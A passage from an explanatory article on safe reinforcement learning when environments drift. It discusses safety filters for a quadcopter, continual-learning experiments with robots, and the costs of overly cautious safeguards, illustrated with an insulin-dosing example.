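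In tests with a real quadcopter, the repaired filter avoided a hidden obstacle in all ten trials and got the aircraft past a fan in nine of ten. A filter that ignored the new information failed every time. The scores settled within two seconds of the obstacle coming into view. Compared with two seconds, a drift over several months is practically stationary, so the method should have ample time to follow it, although Tonkens and colleagues tested only sudden changes. But somebody must measure the drift, which is the harder requirement. In the fan test, a simulated sensor reported the wind, and the researchers had worked out beforehand how strong the wind could be. If a motor wears out and no sensor reports it, the method won't start repairing the filter. The method also needs an accurate model of the robot, and has run in real time only with up to four state variables.

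*Safe continual reinforcement learning* aims to keep an agent safe while it learns a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) assume that changes are sudden, large and announced to the agent. They acknowledge that real change can be gradual and subtle, but describe abrupt change as the "more challenging" case. That is plausible for an agent that has to relearn how to move, but abrupt change may not be the harder case for a safety test, which can fail because a change is too subtle to detect.

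In one simulation by Coursey and colleagues, a robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit while it repeatedly loses a front or back leg and gets it back, with a change every million steps. In another, a robot arm must do everyday tasks without knocking over a coffee mug. They found that existing methods generally failed to both respect the safety limits and remember earlier conditions. Their own two methods, which discourage changes to the parts of the neural network that mattered in earlier conditions, only partly reduced this conflict.

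The conflict also matters for slow change. Forgetting old data helps an agent follow drift in one direction, but under a yearly cycle it also erases what the agent learned last winter. These experiments don't show how quickly that would happen, because none of them involved gradual drift.

### What too much caution costs

Every safeguard against drift has drawbacks, and it brings little benefit if the environment is nearly stationary. Some precautions can even be dangerous.

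Discarding old data is one of them. Suppose a change detector raises a false alarm and the insulin agent starts again with a single day of readings. Its estimate of the effect of one unit then has a typical error of 10, so if the true value is 50, there is about a 2% chance that it estimates 30 or less. At an estimate of 30, it gives 3.3 units for a reading of 220, and the reading falls to 53. After 22 days, the typical error falls to about 2. A restarted agent should therefore use the doctor's dose until it has enough new data, or keep the old estimate as a starting point.

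False alarms also add up across many patients. In a clinic with 1,000 patients and one reading each per day, the CUSUM detector described earlier raises about one false alarm a day at a threshold of 5. If every alarm puts a patient back on the original dose for 22 days, about 24 patients are on it needlessly at any time. Raising the threshold to 12 reduces false alarms to about one every three years, but the detector then takes longer to detect real changes.

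A stricter safety test delays good policies as well as bad ones. If nothing is changing and a test on past averages would approve a better dose after 50 days, a forecasting test like SPIN would take about 200 days because it needs four times as much data. The patient would spend the extra 150 days on the worse dose.

A filter can also prevent accidents by stopping the agent from completing its task. Tonkens and colleagues simulated a quadcopter whose filter allowed an action only if the aircraft could still stop and hover safely afterwards. The quadcopter never hit the obstacle in its way, but it never found a route around it. It may be acceptable for a quadcopter to stay in place for a while, but a patient who needs insulin cannot wait in the same way, and too small a dose is also harmful.

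Keeping the old policy is a safe response to drift only while that policy remains safe. Suppose that in the original insulin example a clinic notices the drift on day 150 and suspends dose changes while it investigates. The doctor's two units still lower a reading of 220 to a safe 90 that day, but if the investigation takes another 150 days, the same dose would lower it to a dangerous 60.
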